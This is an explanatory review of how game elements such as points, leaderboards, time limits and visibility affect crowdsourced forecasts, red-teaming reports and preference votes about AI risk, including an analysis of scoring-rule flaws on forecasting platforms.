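# How points, leaderboards, time limits and visibility shape crowdsourced judgments of AI risk

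## What is collected, and how its value is judged

Gamified elicitation gathers judgments through an activity with game elements such as points, levels, ranks, timers or prizes. Organisations that study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to hear from more people than they could interview or hire. These risks range from faults in present systems, such as a chatbot that repeats an ethnic stereotype, to possible events decades away, including human extinction. Participants submit a probability, a failure they have found in an AI system, or a preference between two options.

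Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people estimated, among many other things, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Some were specialists in the risks concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts.

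Found failures come from red-teaming, the deliberate probing of an AI system to find harmful or faulty behaviour. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asia-Pacific countries, to look for cultural bias in four language models. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), participants flagged biased answers, such as those based on stereotypes about women at work, and gave their reasons.

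Voting games collect preferences. On compar:IA, a French government website, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. The site has collected more than 250,000 votes since October 2024 (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, *compar:IA*, 2026). An organiser could ask voters to choose between two AI policies in the same way. Of these three examples, only the tournament concerns catastrophic risk. The Singapore contest tested for present faults, and the French votes are about ordinary chatbot answers.

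Organisers adopted games for several practical reasons. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 which showed that systematic scoring can identify unusually accurate people and methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) bases its case for more tournaments on this result. Contests are also simpler to fund. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that one large prize draws more attention than many small payments and spares the organiser the cost of making them. Most red-teaming took place inside companies until a 2023 contest at the hacker convention DEF CON opened it to the public. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reported the organisers' figures, and Mislove (2023), in *Red Teaming Large Language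 Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, presented the event on the White House website as the first of its kind. IMDA gives coverage as another reason, since no single body can test a model across all the world's languages and cultures. But after its contest, IMDA described human red-teaming and the checking of its results as very resource-intensive, and began to look at automation.

### Outcomes, validators and unchecked votes

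Probability forecasts are usually judged by comparing them with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* does this for 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI test scores and the price of hydrogen. The question about extinction by 2100 will have no answer for more than seven decades, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

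Two papers propose ways around this problem. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats outcomes as the best standard for judging forecasts and adds a second-best one, intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a person predicts other participants' forecasts. Organisers can measure it within days, and reciprocal scoring uses it to reward long-range forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends scoring people on AI milestones six to 24 months away and then giving the better forecasters more weight. The tournament's data so far lend little support to this second approach. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the 38 settled questions and estimates of long-term risk, so organisers cannot yet use short-run accuracy to decide whether to trust the pessimists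 or the optimists.

When a participant reports a failure, it goes through validation, in which judges, raters or software decide, independently of the finder, whether the submission earns points. Under the rules of GSMA's *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest run by the mobile operators' trade association, two of three judges must approve a submission. IMDA trained its annotators on a written guide to what counts as harmful and how to treat borderline cases. Infosecurity Magazine reported that expert judges in a 2025 contest by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, scored submissions on how severe and how broad the harm was, and on whether the finding was new and reproducible. By contrast, in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), which tested simulated apps for leaks of protected data, participants succeeded by obtaining a valid "flag", the hidden item that marks a challenge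 as solved. Such a fixed check leaves little to dispute, but it works only for failures the organiser has foreseen. Open-ended harms need human judgment, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed six exercises and the research literature, found no consensus on how to assess the results.

No later event or judge can show that a preference is wrong, for example when a voter likes the shorter of two answers. Organisers can check only whether the voter read both answers and whether voters as a group resemble the public whose taste they want to know.

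### Quality, diversity and strategic slant

Quality means how accurate a forecast is, or how well a reported failure or rating survives independent checking. Diversity is how widely contributions spread over people, topics, kinds of harm or lines of reasoning. Strategic slant is the gap between what a contributor believes or would naturally report and what the reward makes it profitable to report. Researchers can look for all three in every kind of contribution, though with very different confidence:

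| Contribution | Quality | Diversity | Strategic slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Score against the outcome; until then, accuracy in predicting other skilled forecasters | Spread of the numbers and of the written reasons | Shift in forecasts when similar groups face different rewards |
| Found failure | Share of submissions that validators accept; severity; reproducibility | Coverage of harms, languages and finders | Change in the mix of reports when the points change |
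| Preference | Agreement between voters; consistency when the same pair returns | Coverage of voters, topics and languages | Difference between votes with and without a stake in the result |

The acceptance rate is the simplest measure of quality for the failures participants report. In Singapore, annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that participants flagged in person and 1,887 of the 3,104 flagged in a later online round, about 60 percent both times. It is less clear why the others were rejected, since a rejected report may be careless, or the participant and the annotator may see harm differently.

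In Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest held in 2023, participants looked for harmless-seeming requests that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. Five professional raters examined every submission, and a participant earned 0.2 points for each rater who judged the request safe and the image unsafe, so a disputed find still earned part of a point (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, *Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024). Participants labelled 821 submissions as sexually explicit, and at least three raters applied that label to 769. Participants labelled 407 as containing stereotypes or bias, and at least three raters applied that label to only 3. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds shape what they see as a stereotype, and they acknowledge that their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. For this kind of harm, the validated score therefore measured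 agreement with a particular panel, and a participant who noticed this would have had a reason to stop reporting stereotypes.

The number of contributions is a poor measure of their diversity. In the same contest, one participant supplied 566 submissions, about 37 percent of the total, while the median among the 88 people who submitted anything was three. The organisers had tried to reward range by multiplying each person's points by a "creativity" score, which rose as that person's requests covered more subjects and more types of failure. Such a multiplier can broaden one person's submissions without bringing in anyone new. Feffer and colleagues report that crowds working under time limits kept to the areas where harmful output was easy to get, so risks that were harder to elicit may have gone untested.

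Voting sites have a similar problem. Science, technology and education make up about a third of the topics on compar:IA, perhaps because schools use it heavily. Visitors can vote without an account, which makes voting easier but means the organisers know little about who voted. Termignon and colleagues therefore call the site's ranking of models indicative.

Diversity among forecasters can make their combined forecast more accurate, because errors in different directions cancel. On the settled questions of the 2022 tournament, the median of participants' forecasts beat the typical individual by roughly one standard deviation. A reward that pushes everyone towards the same answer could reduce that gain, even if each person becomes slightly more accurate.

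Strategic slant is the hardest of the three to observe, since nobody can check what a contributor really believes. The best evidence would come from an experiment that gives similar groups different rewards and compares their answers. Without one, the rules of a contest can at least suggest where to suspect slant. In Singapore, an accepted failure earned three points if the participant reached it with one message to the model, two points for two messages and one point for three. The organisers wanted short examples for building an automated test. In the in-person round, 86 percent of the accepted failures took a single exchange. IMDA takes this as a sign that bias is easy to bring out. That may be true, but participants also earned three times as many points for a one-message failure as for a three-message one, and the figure can't separate the two explanations.

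Votes can be slanted more directly, because anyone with an interest in a model's standing has a reason to vote for it whatever its answer. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) show in *Leaderboard Hacking* that strategic votes can raise a favoured model in public rankings. Strategic slant is harder to identify in forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, strong proponents of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues interpret this as people searching more freely for confirming evidence when the result is less likely to embarrass them. People who search this way may sincerely believe their forecasts, in which case their beliefs are distorted but the slant is not strategic.

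### A score that rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is a mathematical remedy for slant in probability forecasts. It is a formula that gives forecasters the best expected score when they state their true beliefs. The most familiar example is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and for which lower scores are better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

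Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a probability of 0.8. If she reports 0.8, her penalty will be 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Weighted by her own belief, she expects

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16.

If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, the two penalties become 0.01 and 0.81, and she expects

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17.

A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)². The first term reflects her own uncertainty, and her report does not affect it. The second term is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *r* equals *p*.

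The squaring is essential because a penalty equal to the plain distance between forecast and outcome would encourage forecasters to overstate their confidence. The same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.32 from an honest 0.8, 0.26 from 0.9 and only 0.20 from a report of complete certainty.

Economists call a reward scheme incentive compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best strategy. Paying people according to their Brier scores meets that condition if they care only about their expected score. Witkowski and colleagues note that such payments are rare outside laboratories. Most real forecasting contests reward the people at the top of the ranking, and these rank-based prizes can make exaggeration worthwhile again.

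Another weakness of the Brier score, which matters for catastrophes, is that it gives forecasters little incentive to distinguish among very small probabilities. If a forecaster believes a disaster has a 1 percent chance but reports 3 percent, she triples the stated risk, yet her expected penalty rises by only 0.0004. Reporting her true belief still gives her the best expected score, but by a margin few people would notice. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock list finding a scoring rule that motivates such fine distinctions as one of ten challenges for tournaments on existential risk.

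Honest forecasts can still be inaccurate. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025, so the forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. Nothing suggests that either group was insincere. One surprise is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so organisers average scores over many questions.

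### Four game elements, two effects

Organisers shape contributions with four main game elements:

- **Points** put a value on a single contribution. At DEF CON, as Michigan Public (2023) reported, a board modelled on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* offered 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure or event.
- **Leaderboards** rank participants by their points, usually in public.
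- **Time limits** cap the period for work or reward speed. GSMA breaks ties first by the share of submissions that succeeded and then in favour of the participant who finished earlier.
- **Visibility** covers what participants see of one another's answers and what the public sees of theirs. Adversarial Nibbler offered entrants a chance to publish their work at an academic workshop.

Points, leaderboards, time limits and visibility can each change how hard people work (an effort effect) and what they have an incentive to report (a reporting effect). Witkowski and colleagues make a similar distinction between two kinds of contest. In the usual economic model of an innovation contest, entrants choose how much effort to invest, and the organiser wants the best solution. In a forecasting contest, entrants also choose what to report based on what they privately know, and the organiser wants the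 truth.

Almost every contributor can either improve their work or tailor it to the scoring. A forecaster who wants to climb the leaderboard can read more about the question or adjust her forecast away from what she believes. A red-teamer can test for longer, or can drop a worrying but debatable failure in favour of one that the judges are sure to accept. Time spent guessing what rivals will submit also leaves less time to study the question.

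A points total can rise because people work harder or because the reward changes what they report, so the total alone can't distinguish the two. People who are working harder should spend longer on the task and do better on an independent check. If the reward is changing what they report, their answers shift in the direction it favours, whether or not they become more accurate. The difference matters to an organiser considering a larger prize, because more money may fix low effort, but under a scheme that is not incentive compatible it also gives people more reason to report something they don't believe.

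## What points and leaderboards do to effort and quality

Most studies comparing work with and without game elements have used routine online jobs such as labelling pictures. None of the studies asked people to forecast a danger or report a harmful failure, so the results apply to AI risk only by analogy. The closest one used a game that paid players for exposing an AI's mistakes about everyday facts.

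### More work of about the same quality

Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017), in *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, asked 273 volunteers to describe the mood of 15 abstract paintings in short tags. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the website, chosen at random. The plain version had no game elements, and the points version awarded 100 points per tag. The leaderboard version also ranked people against four fictitious rivals, whose scores equalled 10, 30, 60 and 100 tags. The levels version showed no rivals, but people rose a level at each of those totals. Two raters then scored how well the tags fitted the paintings, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good).

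| Version | People | Tags per person | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68 | 54 | 1.44 |
| Points | 75 | 64 | 1.39 |
| Leaderboard | 65 | 76 | 1.42 |
| Levels | 65 | 73 | 1.44 |

Points raised output by 0.44 standard deviations over the plain version. Compared with the points group, output was higher by another 0.39 in the leaderboard group and 0.35 in the levels group. Since the leaderboard and levels groups did not differ reliably, most of the extra gain probably came from having a target rather than from seeing rivals.

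Tag quality did not change by more than chance could explain. This is mildly reassuring, because every tag earned points whether or not it fitted, so people could have padded their lists. However, people who wrote more tags tended to write worse ones (a correlation of −0.38), and the groups were too small to rule out a modest loss of quality. The game elements also did not make people enjoy the task more or feel more competent at it. Mekler and colleagues conclude that points, levels and leaderboards acted as external incentives that promoted quantity. Participants spent only about 22 minutes on the study, so it can't show whether the gain in quantity lasts.

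A newer study, *Game On?* (Gamboa, Niayeshnia and colleagues, 2026), found no reliable gain from game elements. Online workers earned ten cents a session for judging whether boxes drawn on photographs contained a car. Some saw a plain version of the task, and others saw one with experience points, badges and a progress bar. Among the 470 workers in the larger of two rounds, enjoyment, accuracy and the number of sessions did not differ reliably between the versions. But nobody could complete more than three sessions, and the median worker completed all three in both versions, which left little room for game elements to raise output. The task was also so easy that extra care could hardly have improved accuracy. An earlier round with 89 workers had found weak signs that women enjoyed the gamified version more. Those signs did not appear in the larger round, where women were slightly less accurate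 with the game elements than without them.

In other studies, gamified tasks produced lower-quality work. Gamboa and colleagues describe an experiment by Walter and colleagues (2022) in which paid workers labelled more 3D data in a gamified version but made more errors, and the increase in volume shrank among returning workers. When Carlier and colleagues (2016) turned outlining objects in images into a game, quality fell considerably, which they attributed to players concentrating on the game.

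The kind of game element may matter too. *Gamification and Knowledge Sharing* (Tang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 25 studies of knowledge sharing on public websites or inside organisations. Immersive elements, which usually include stories and avatars, increased both the quantity and quality of sharing more than social elements or achievement elements, a category that normally includes points and leaderboards. Game elements also increased quantity more on public sites than inside organisations, but improved quality less. Adding a leaderboard to a public contest is therefore more likely to bring in more submissions than better ones.

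### Working for the counter

Short experiments can't show what happens when people arrange their habits around a score. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, provided some evidence by accident. Until 19 May 2016, each profile showed how many days in a row its owner had contributed and the owner's longest streak. GitHub then removed both counters without notice. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) compared the activity of 433,138 developers before and after the change.

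Long streaks became rarer after the change. Among streaks that lasted at least 14 days, 4.4 percent of those that began in early 2016 went past 100 days, compared with 2.0 percent of those that began a year later. Before the change, developers seem to have been doing the minimum to keep their streaks going. In the year before it, 36 percent of the days in streaks of 60 days or more contained a single contribution, and the share passed 40 percent near the end of a streak. In the following year, the shares were 32 percent and roughly 36 percent. Moldon and colleagues doubt that contributions made to keep a streak going were useful, though they did not measure quality.

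Other effects are less certain. The share of contributions that developers made at weekends fell by only 0.09 percentage points overall, and by 0.34 points among those with streaks of 20 days or more. A statistical model of the weeks around the change estimated drops of between 2.4 and 9.9 points, depending on how many weeks it included. Streaks of a month or more became less clustered among developers who followed one another, which may mean that people had been trying to keep up with their friends' streaks. Clustering did not decline for streaks of about a week.

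About 1,600 of the developers also had a target to keep them going, because they had copied a template for a challenge to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up soon after the counters vanished, but others still reached 100 days, and many of those stopped almost as soon as they got there. As in the tagging experiment, a target could drive output without a public ranking.

GitHub removed the counters for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and other changes between 2016 and 2017 may explain part of the decline. They probably don't explain all of it, because streaks dropped sharply right after the removal. A forecasting site that displayed a count of daily updates may well get similar token updates.

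A score that counts volume can do more damage when participants can automate their contributions. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week wargame in which 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities ran bots on an invented social network. Each team supported one of two candidates in a fictional election, and language models played the 4,000 voters. A team earned a "story score" when voters changed their opinions after reading its posts, and an "engagement score" for likes and reposts. A public leaderboard showed both scores.

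The teams' bots published 7,068,206 posts, about 60 percent of everything on the network and an average of more than 2,300 per team per day. Vassar and colleagues report that most teams put volume ahead of subtle influence, and they attribute this to the engagement score. The students' own accounts support this less strongly. In the closing survey, seven of the 44 descriptions of strategy included a switch to spamming, in some cases after the team saw that the scoring favoured quantity.

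The story score may also have encouraged teams to spam. Whenever a voter changed an opinion, the system credited every team whose posts that voter had read since the last update. A team whose posts reached more voters could therefore get credit for changes its rivals had caused. Vassar and colleagues suggest that a future version should reward lasting changes of opinion and give diminishing returns for extra posts. Diminishing returns would weaken the incentive to spam under either score.

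### Paying players to beat an AI

Organisers can also use points to ask for a particular kind of contribution. *CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of everyday knowledge for AI systems, built through a game in which people tried to write yes-or-no questions that an AI would get wrong. The researchers recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $4.40 for 300 points. The AI systems are long out of date, but the game is still one of the best-documented examples of how players respond to a scoring table.

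For each question, the game suggested a topic, such as "playing card", and a linking phrase, such as "is capable of". One player used both to write the claim that a playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese. The AI answered, and the player marked its answer right or wrong. Other players then answered the question independently, and a statistical model used their answers to keep or discard the question, or correct its answer.

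A player who beat the AI earned 5 points, plus 4 for each suggested phrase in the question. If the AI was right, the player got 3 points for trying and no bonus for the phrases. The organisers deducted 3 points for a discarded question and 2 points if validation produced a different answer from the player's. For a player who used both phrases, the payoffs were as follows:

| Question | Award | Deduction | Total |
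|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and sound; the AI gets it wrong | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Easy and sound; the AI gets it right | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Bad; player marks the AI right; discarded | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Bad; player marks the AI wrong; discarded | 13 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound; the AI gets it right, but the player marks it wrong | 13 | 2 | 11 |

An honest hard question was worth about 19 cents and an easy one about 4 cents, so players had good reason to look for real weaknesses. The last two rows assume that players kept their original award, because Talmor and colleagues describe only a deduction. If so, a player who falsely marked a correct AI as mistaken earned 11 points, against 3 for telling the truth. A 2-point penalty could not prevent this misreporting by itself, although Talmor and colleagues write that the deduction does prevent it. If a failed question also cancelled the award, the last two totals would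 be −3 and −2, and players would have no incentive to misreport.

The incentive to validate carefully was also weak. Validators earned 2 points per question. One in ten questions was a test with a known answer, and they lost 1 point if they got it wrong. Someone who answered yes or no at random would average 1.85 points per question, compared with 2 for a perfect validator. The organisers instead protected the data by keeping questions only from players who answered at least 60 percent of the test items correctly and had less than 30 percent of their own questions discarded.

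This left 14,343 of the players' 144,682 questions in the final dataset, which cost about half as much per question as an earlier version made without a game. The bonuses spread the questions over many subjects. The suggested topic was used in 98.3 percent of them, and no topic appeared in more than 0.2 percent. But of the 2,537 people who played, only 351 contributed to the final dataset, and 55 of those wrote more than 85 percent of its questions. As in Adversarial Nibbler, the habits of thought of a few people presumably shaped most of the material.

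A fixed table of points also encourages players to find one trick and repeat it. To discourage this, Talmor and colleagues retrained the AI on the players' questions when the total number of questions reached 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. Once the AI had learned to handle a trick, a question that used it earned 3 points instead of 13, and the player had to look for a new weakness. Over the retrainings, the accuracy of two much larger models on newly written questions also fell, from 0.74 to 0.66, so the players were not just exploiting the quirks of one AI. But they wrote about 86 percent of all the questions after the last retraining, so the AI stayed the same for most of the game.

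Feedback seems to have helped as well. The organisers began showing players a bar chart of how often they beat the AI, how many of their questions passed validation and how accurately they validated others' work. Anything above 30 percent appeared in green. Players beat the AI 26.8 percent of the time on average in the ten days before the chart was introduced, and 35 percent in the ten days after. Talmor and colleagues did not test the chart in a randomised trial. Players also gained practice over those weeks, and some of the weaker ones may have left, so the chart may not explain the whole rise.

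### Penalties and hard questions

The organisers also introduced the 3-point penalty and daily notices listing which of a player's questions validators had overruled or the filter had discarded. The share of questions on which validators agreed with the author rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the questions also became easier. The share of new questions that Unicorn, one of the two larger models, answered correctly rose from 0.66 to almost 0.70. Talmor and colleagues attribute this to players becoming more hesitant to write questions that validators might find too difficult. This too is a before-and-after comparison, and because the notices and the penalty were introduced together, we can't tell which made players more cautious.

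The size of the penalty can decide which kind of question pays. Suppose a cautious question beats the AI 20 percent of the time and always passes validation. An ambitious one beats it 50 percent of the time but fails validation 30 percent of the time, whether or not it beat the AI. If the player uses both phrases and failure costs only 3 points, the expected payoffs are

cautious: 3 + 10 × 0.2 = 5.0

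ambitious: 3 + 10 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.3 = 7.1.

If failure also cancels the award, the ambitious question is worth only 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 3 = 4.7, and the cautious one becomes the better choice. This harsher rule would remove the reward for false claims of victory, but it would also steer honest players away from the questions the organisers most wanted. If players did keep their awards in the real game, ambitious questions still earned many points after the notices began, so seeing their own rejected work may have affected players more than losing the points did.

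In CommonsenseQA 2.0, validators could answer "don't know" or mark a question as sensitive, and the filter grouped both with bad questions. The organisers removed a few hundred questions that validators had marked as sensitive because they touched on subjects such as race, gender or politics. Filtering this way makes sense for a test of common knowledge, but in a search for harmful AI behaviour it would penalise reports on those subjects and any finding that only a specialist could recognise.

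An earlier game, *Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021), tried to deter errors without a separate panel of judges. Google employees wrote true or false claims from Wikipedia pages, and other players, called voters, had to pick the false claim out of two. A voter started with 120 points and lost some as time passed and with every hint. If the voter chose correctly, the voter kept the remaining points and the writer received the points the voter had lost, for example 50 for the voter and 70 for the writer. If the voter chose wrongly, neither got any points.

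Under this rule, a claim earns its author the most points when voters get it right, but only slowly and with help. Authors gain nothing from a claim that is impossible to judge, so they have less reason to write one. But they also earn nothing when a sound claim is too hard for voters. Eisenschlos and colleagues examined all 25 claims that they estimated voters would get wrong more often than right, and found errors in only three. The other 22 were legitimate, but their authors earned no points each time one of these claims fooled a voter.

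Organisers can avoid judging hard contributions if they award points only where they already know the answer. Yadav, Tomar and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning*, did this in a game that attracted more than 50,000 players within weeks. Each player saw ten photographs and asked an AI about each one, looking for wrong answers. Five were simple test images on which the organisers sometimes told the AI to include a small error, and players earned 20 points for catching one. The other five were more complex and supplied the data the organisers wanted, but players earned no points for them. The organisers did not tell players which images were which. They used players' results on the test images to estimate how far to trust their reports on the rest, and accepted a report only if they estimated the chance of a real error at more than 80 percent.

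Asking an unusual question didn't affect a player's score in this game. Points and the weekly leaderboard rewarded careful checking, while the difficulty of the questions depended on players' own interest. Yadav and colleagues recognise that players might learn to spot the simpler test images and type nonsense for the others. They report that manual checks of samples found no sign of this, and they gradually added complex images to the test set to make test images harder to distinguish from the rest. The method needs test items that resemble the real ones, and an organiser looking for new kinds of AI failure has few of these.

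## How forecasting platforms turn accuracy into points

A forecasting website scores each forecast, averages the scores over time, often compares them with other people's, and combines the results from many questions into a ranking. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs, but this guarantee covers only the first step. The later steps can give them a reason to misreport their beliefs or to avoid the questions where their judgment would be most useful.

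*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examines these steps on three public sites: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, a site for technology and security questions that began at Georgetown University. The paper's argument is mostly mathematical, so it shows what the rules reward but not how many forecasters respond to those rewards. The argument matters for AI risk partly because the company behind Good Judgment Open recruits superforecasters from the top 2 percent of the site's users, so a fault in the scoring could affect whose forecasts get attention.

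### The score for one forecast

Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Metaculus uses the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It rescales this into a Baseline score, in which a forecast of 50 percent earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100:

Baseline score = 100 × (log₂ *p* + 1),

where *p* is the probability given to the actual outcome. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows, this is a proper scoring rule too.

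The log score distinguishes between small probabilities better than the Brier score does. A forecaster who believes the probability is 1 percent but reports 3 percent raises their expected Brier penalty by about 4 percent and their expected shortfall from a perfect Baseline score by about 16 percent. Metaculus gives this sensitivity to rare events as a reason for using the log score. However, the site accepts no probability below 0.1 percent, so anyone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in 100,000 has to overstate it a hundredfold.

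### Questions that can end early

A forecast on these sites stands until its author changes it, and the score is an average over time. Forecasters therefore gain by starting early and keeping up with the news. This suits an organiser who wants up-to-date estimates, but a person with good judgment and little spare time can score badly.

Averaging over time causes a more serious problem when a question can end before its deadline. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives the formula used by Cultivate Labs, which supplies Good Judgment Open's software. For each day, the formula subtracts the crowd's median Brier score from the forecaster's own. It then averages these differences and multiplies the result by the participation rate, the share of the question's days on which the forecaster had an active forecast. If a question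 planned for a year ends after two weeks, the average and the participation rate cover only those two weeks.

Suppose a question asks whether a company will release a certain AI model this year. There is a 10 percent chance of a release within two weeks, and if that doesn't happen, there will be no release this year. A forecaster reports *r* for the first two weeks and 0 after that. Leaving out the crowd's score, which she can't affect, she expects a penalty of

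0.1 × (1 − *r*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *r*².

If the release happens, her early forecast gets full weight. If it doesn't, the early forecast counts for only two weeks out of 52. Overstating the probability is therefore cheap, and the expected penalty is lowest at

*r* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74.

The numbers are Sempere and Lawsen's, and they prove that the participation-weighted Brier score is not a proper scoring rule. Their remedy is to weight each day by the question's scheduled length, whether or not it ends early. The table shows her expected penalty under both methods:

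| Report in the first two weeks | Weighted by actual length | Weighted by scheduled length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent (her belief) | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 74 percent | 0.026 | 0.019 |

The incentive to exaggerate grows as the early period becomes a smaller share of the time the question is open. If an event can happen only on the first day of a two-year question, someone who believes it has a 1 percent chance should report about 88 percent. Sempere and Lawsen put this figure above 99 percent, but they appear to have entered the belief as 1 instead of 0.01.

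Metaculus has fixed this flaw. When a question ends early, it scores everyone zero for the remaining days until the scheduled close and includes those zeros in the average. Metaculus gives the example of a worker who may be fired after a review this week. If she reports 99 percent for the first week instead of her honest 24 percent, her expected Baseline score rises from 36 to 68 without the zeros, but falls from 56 to 48 with them.

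The fix weakens the reward for being right early. If a ten-year question resolves Yes after one year, a forecaster who reported 90 percent throughout gets about 8 points instead of 85. Reporting her true probability is still her best strategy, but she has little reason to spend a week on research.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the problem and had raised it with IARPA during the agency's tournament, but that other participants voted against a correction. It added that superforecasters work on a separate platform with a proper scoring rule. It is unclear whether the public site has since changed its method.

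The scoring flaw probably did not decide who won IARPA's tournament. By Good Judgment's figures, the superforecasters' median forecast was 35 to 72 percent more accurate than any other research team's, while Sempere and Lawsen put the possible advantage from exploiting the scoring at 10 to 20 percent. There is also little evidence that forecasters exploited it. Sempere and Lawsen point to a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, on which the crowd's early forecasts looked too high, but they doubt that people inflated them deliberately. Forecasters may instead learn habits that the score rewards without intending to exploit it. Even if the average effect is small, the flaw could still mislead someone relying on a single forecast about an imminent danger, where the distortion can be largest.

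Schuler and colleagues criticize the formula because a forecaster doing worse than the crowd loses fewer points by starting late, even though late mistakes are less excusable because more information is available. They propose giving later errors more weight and treating a day without a forecast as the worst possible error. But their score still depends on how long the question actually stayed open. In the example above, the early report that earns the most points would rise from 74 percent to about 93 percent under their score.

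### Measuring forecasters against the crowd

Some questions are harder than others, so platforms often compare people who answered the same ones. Sempere and Lawsen prove that such a comparison can reward someone who knows nothing. Suppose three people put the chance that an AI model will pass a test at 10, 20 and 60 percent. A fourth person copies their average, 30 percent. These are the Brier penalties:

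| Outcome | Average penalty of the three | Copier's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Model passes | 0.537 | 0.490 |
| Model fails | 0.137 | 0.090 |

The copier's penalty is 0.047 lower than the group's average penalty, whichever way the question resolves. This gap equals the variance of the group's forecasts, because a group's average penalty is always the penalty of its average forecast plus that variance. Copying therefore helps most on questions where people disagree most, including many about AI risk.

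The proof assumes a comparison with the group's average score. Cultivate Labs' formula uses the median instead, so someone who copies the median forecast scores about zero, the same as someone who doesn't answer. Metaculus once used a similar comparison in its tournaments, and calculated that a bot copying the crowd's median would score exactly zero. The median is hard to beat, so most participants had negative scores, which many found demoralising.

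Metaculus began replacing that score in late 2023 with the Peer score, an idea it credits to Sempere. The Peer score is the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. The scores on each question add up to zero, so more people can finish with a positive result. This makes the score less discouraging for ordinary forecasters, but it also rewards copying the crowd again. In the example above, the copier would earn 27 points if the model passed and 6 if it failed. Metaculus displays a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, not a plain average, so a copier may lose points on some questions, but the site expects this crowd forecast to have a positive Peer score on most of them.

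For many questions, Metaculus limits copying by hiding the crowd forecast when the question opens. Some questions also use a spot score, which copying can't improve because it counts only the forecast standing at one moment, usually just as the crowd forecast appears. Copying can still improve the ordinary time-averaged score, because the crowd forecast is usually hidden for only two or three days, which is less than 0.1 percent of a ten-year question.

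Sempere and Lawsen argue that newcomers who start from the crowd forecast and adjust it slightly may improve it and gain useful practice. But forecasters who copy it on hundreds of questions and rarely return to them cause trouble, because their old forecasts make the crowd forecast slower to respond to news.

A comparative score also discourages people from sharing what they know, since a rival can use it. Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes. After a first round with few comments, the organisers required each participant to post at least three. One of the site's ten best forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen that he or she commented less after realising it was better not to share. Eight of the top ten had commented on at most 16 percent of the questions they forecast, though one had commented on 60 percent.

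These rates don't show how much people would have shared under another score. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, the successor to CSET-Foretell, also ranked people against the crowd, yet its users wrote roughly nine rationales for every ten forecasts. The site asked for a rationale with each forecast, so asking directly may largely overcome the incentive to keep quiet, at least in the number of comments. Metaculus now awards separate medals for comments that other users upvote.

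### Adding up the questions

A forecaster's overall rank depends on whether the platform adds or averages her scores. Both methods can make easy questions attractive, even to someone who knows the true probability of every event and always reports it:

| True probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.01 | 92 |
| 10 percent | 0.09 | 53 |
| 40 percent | 0.24 | 3 |
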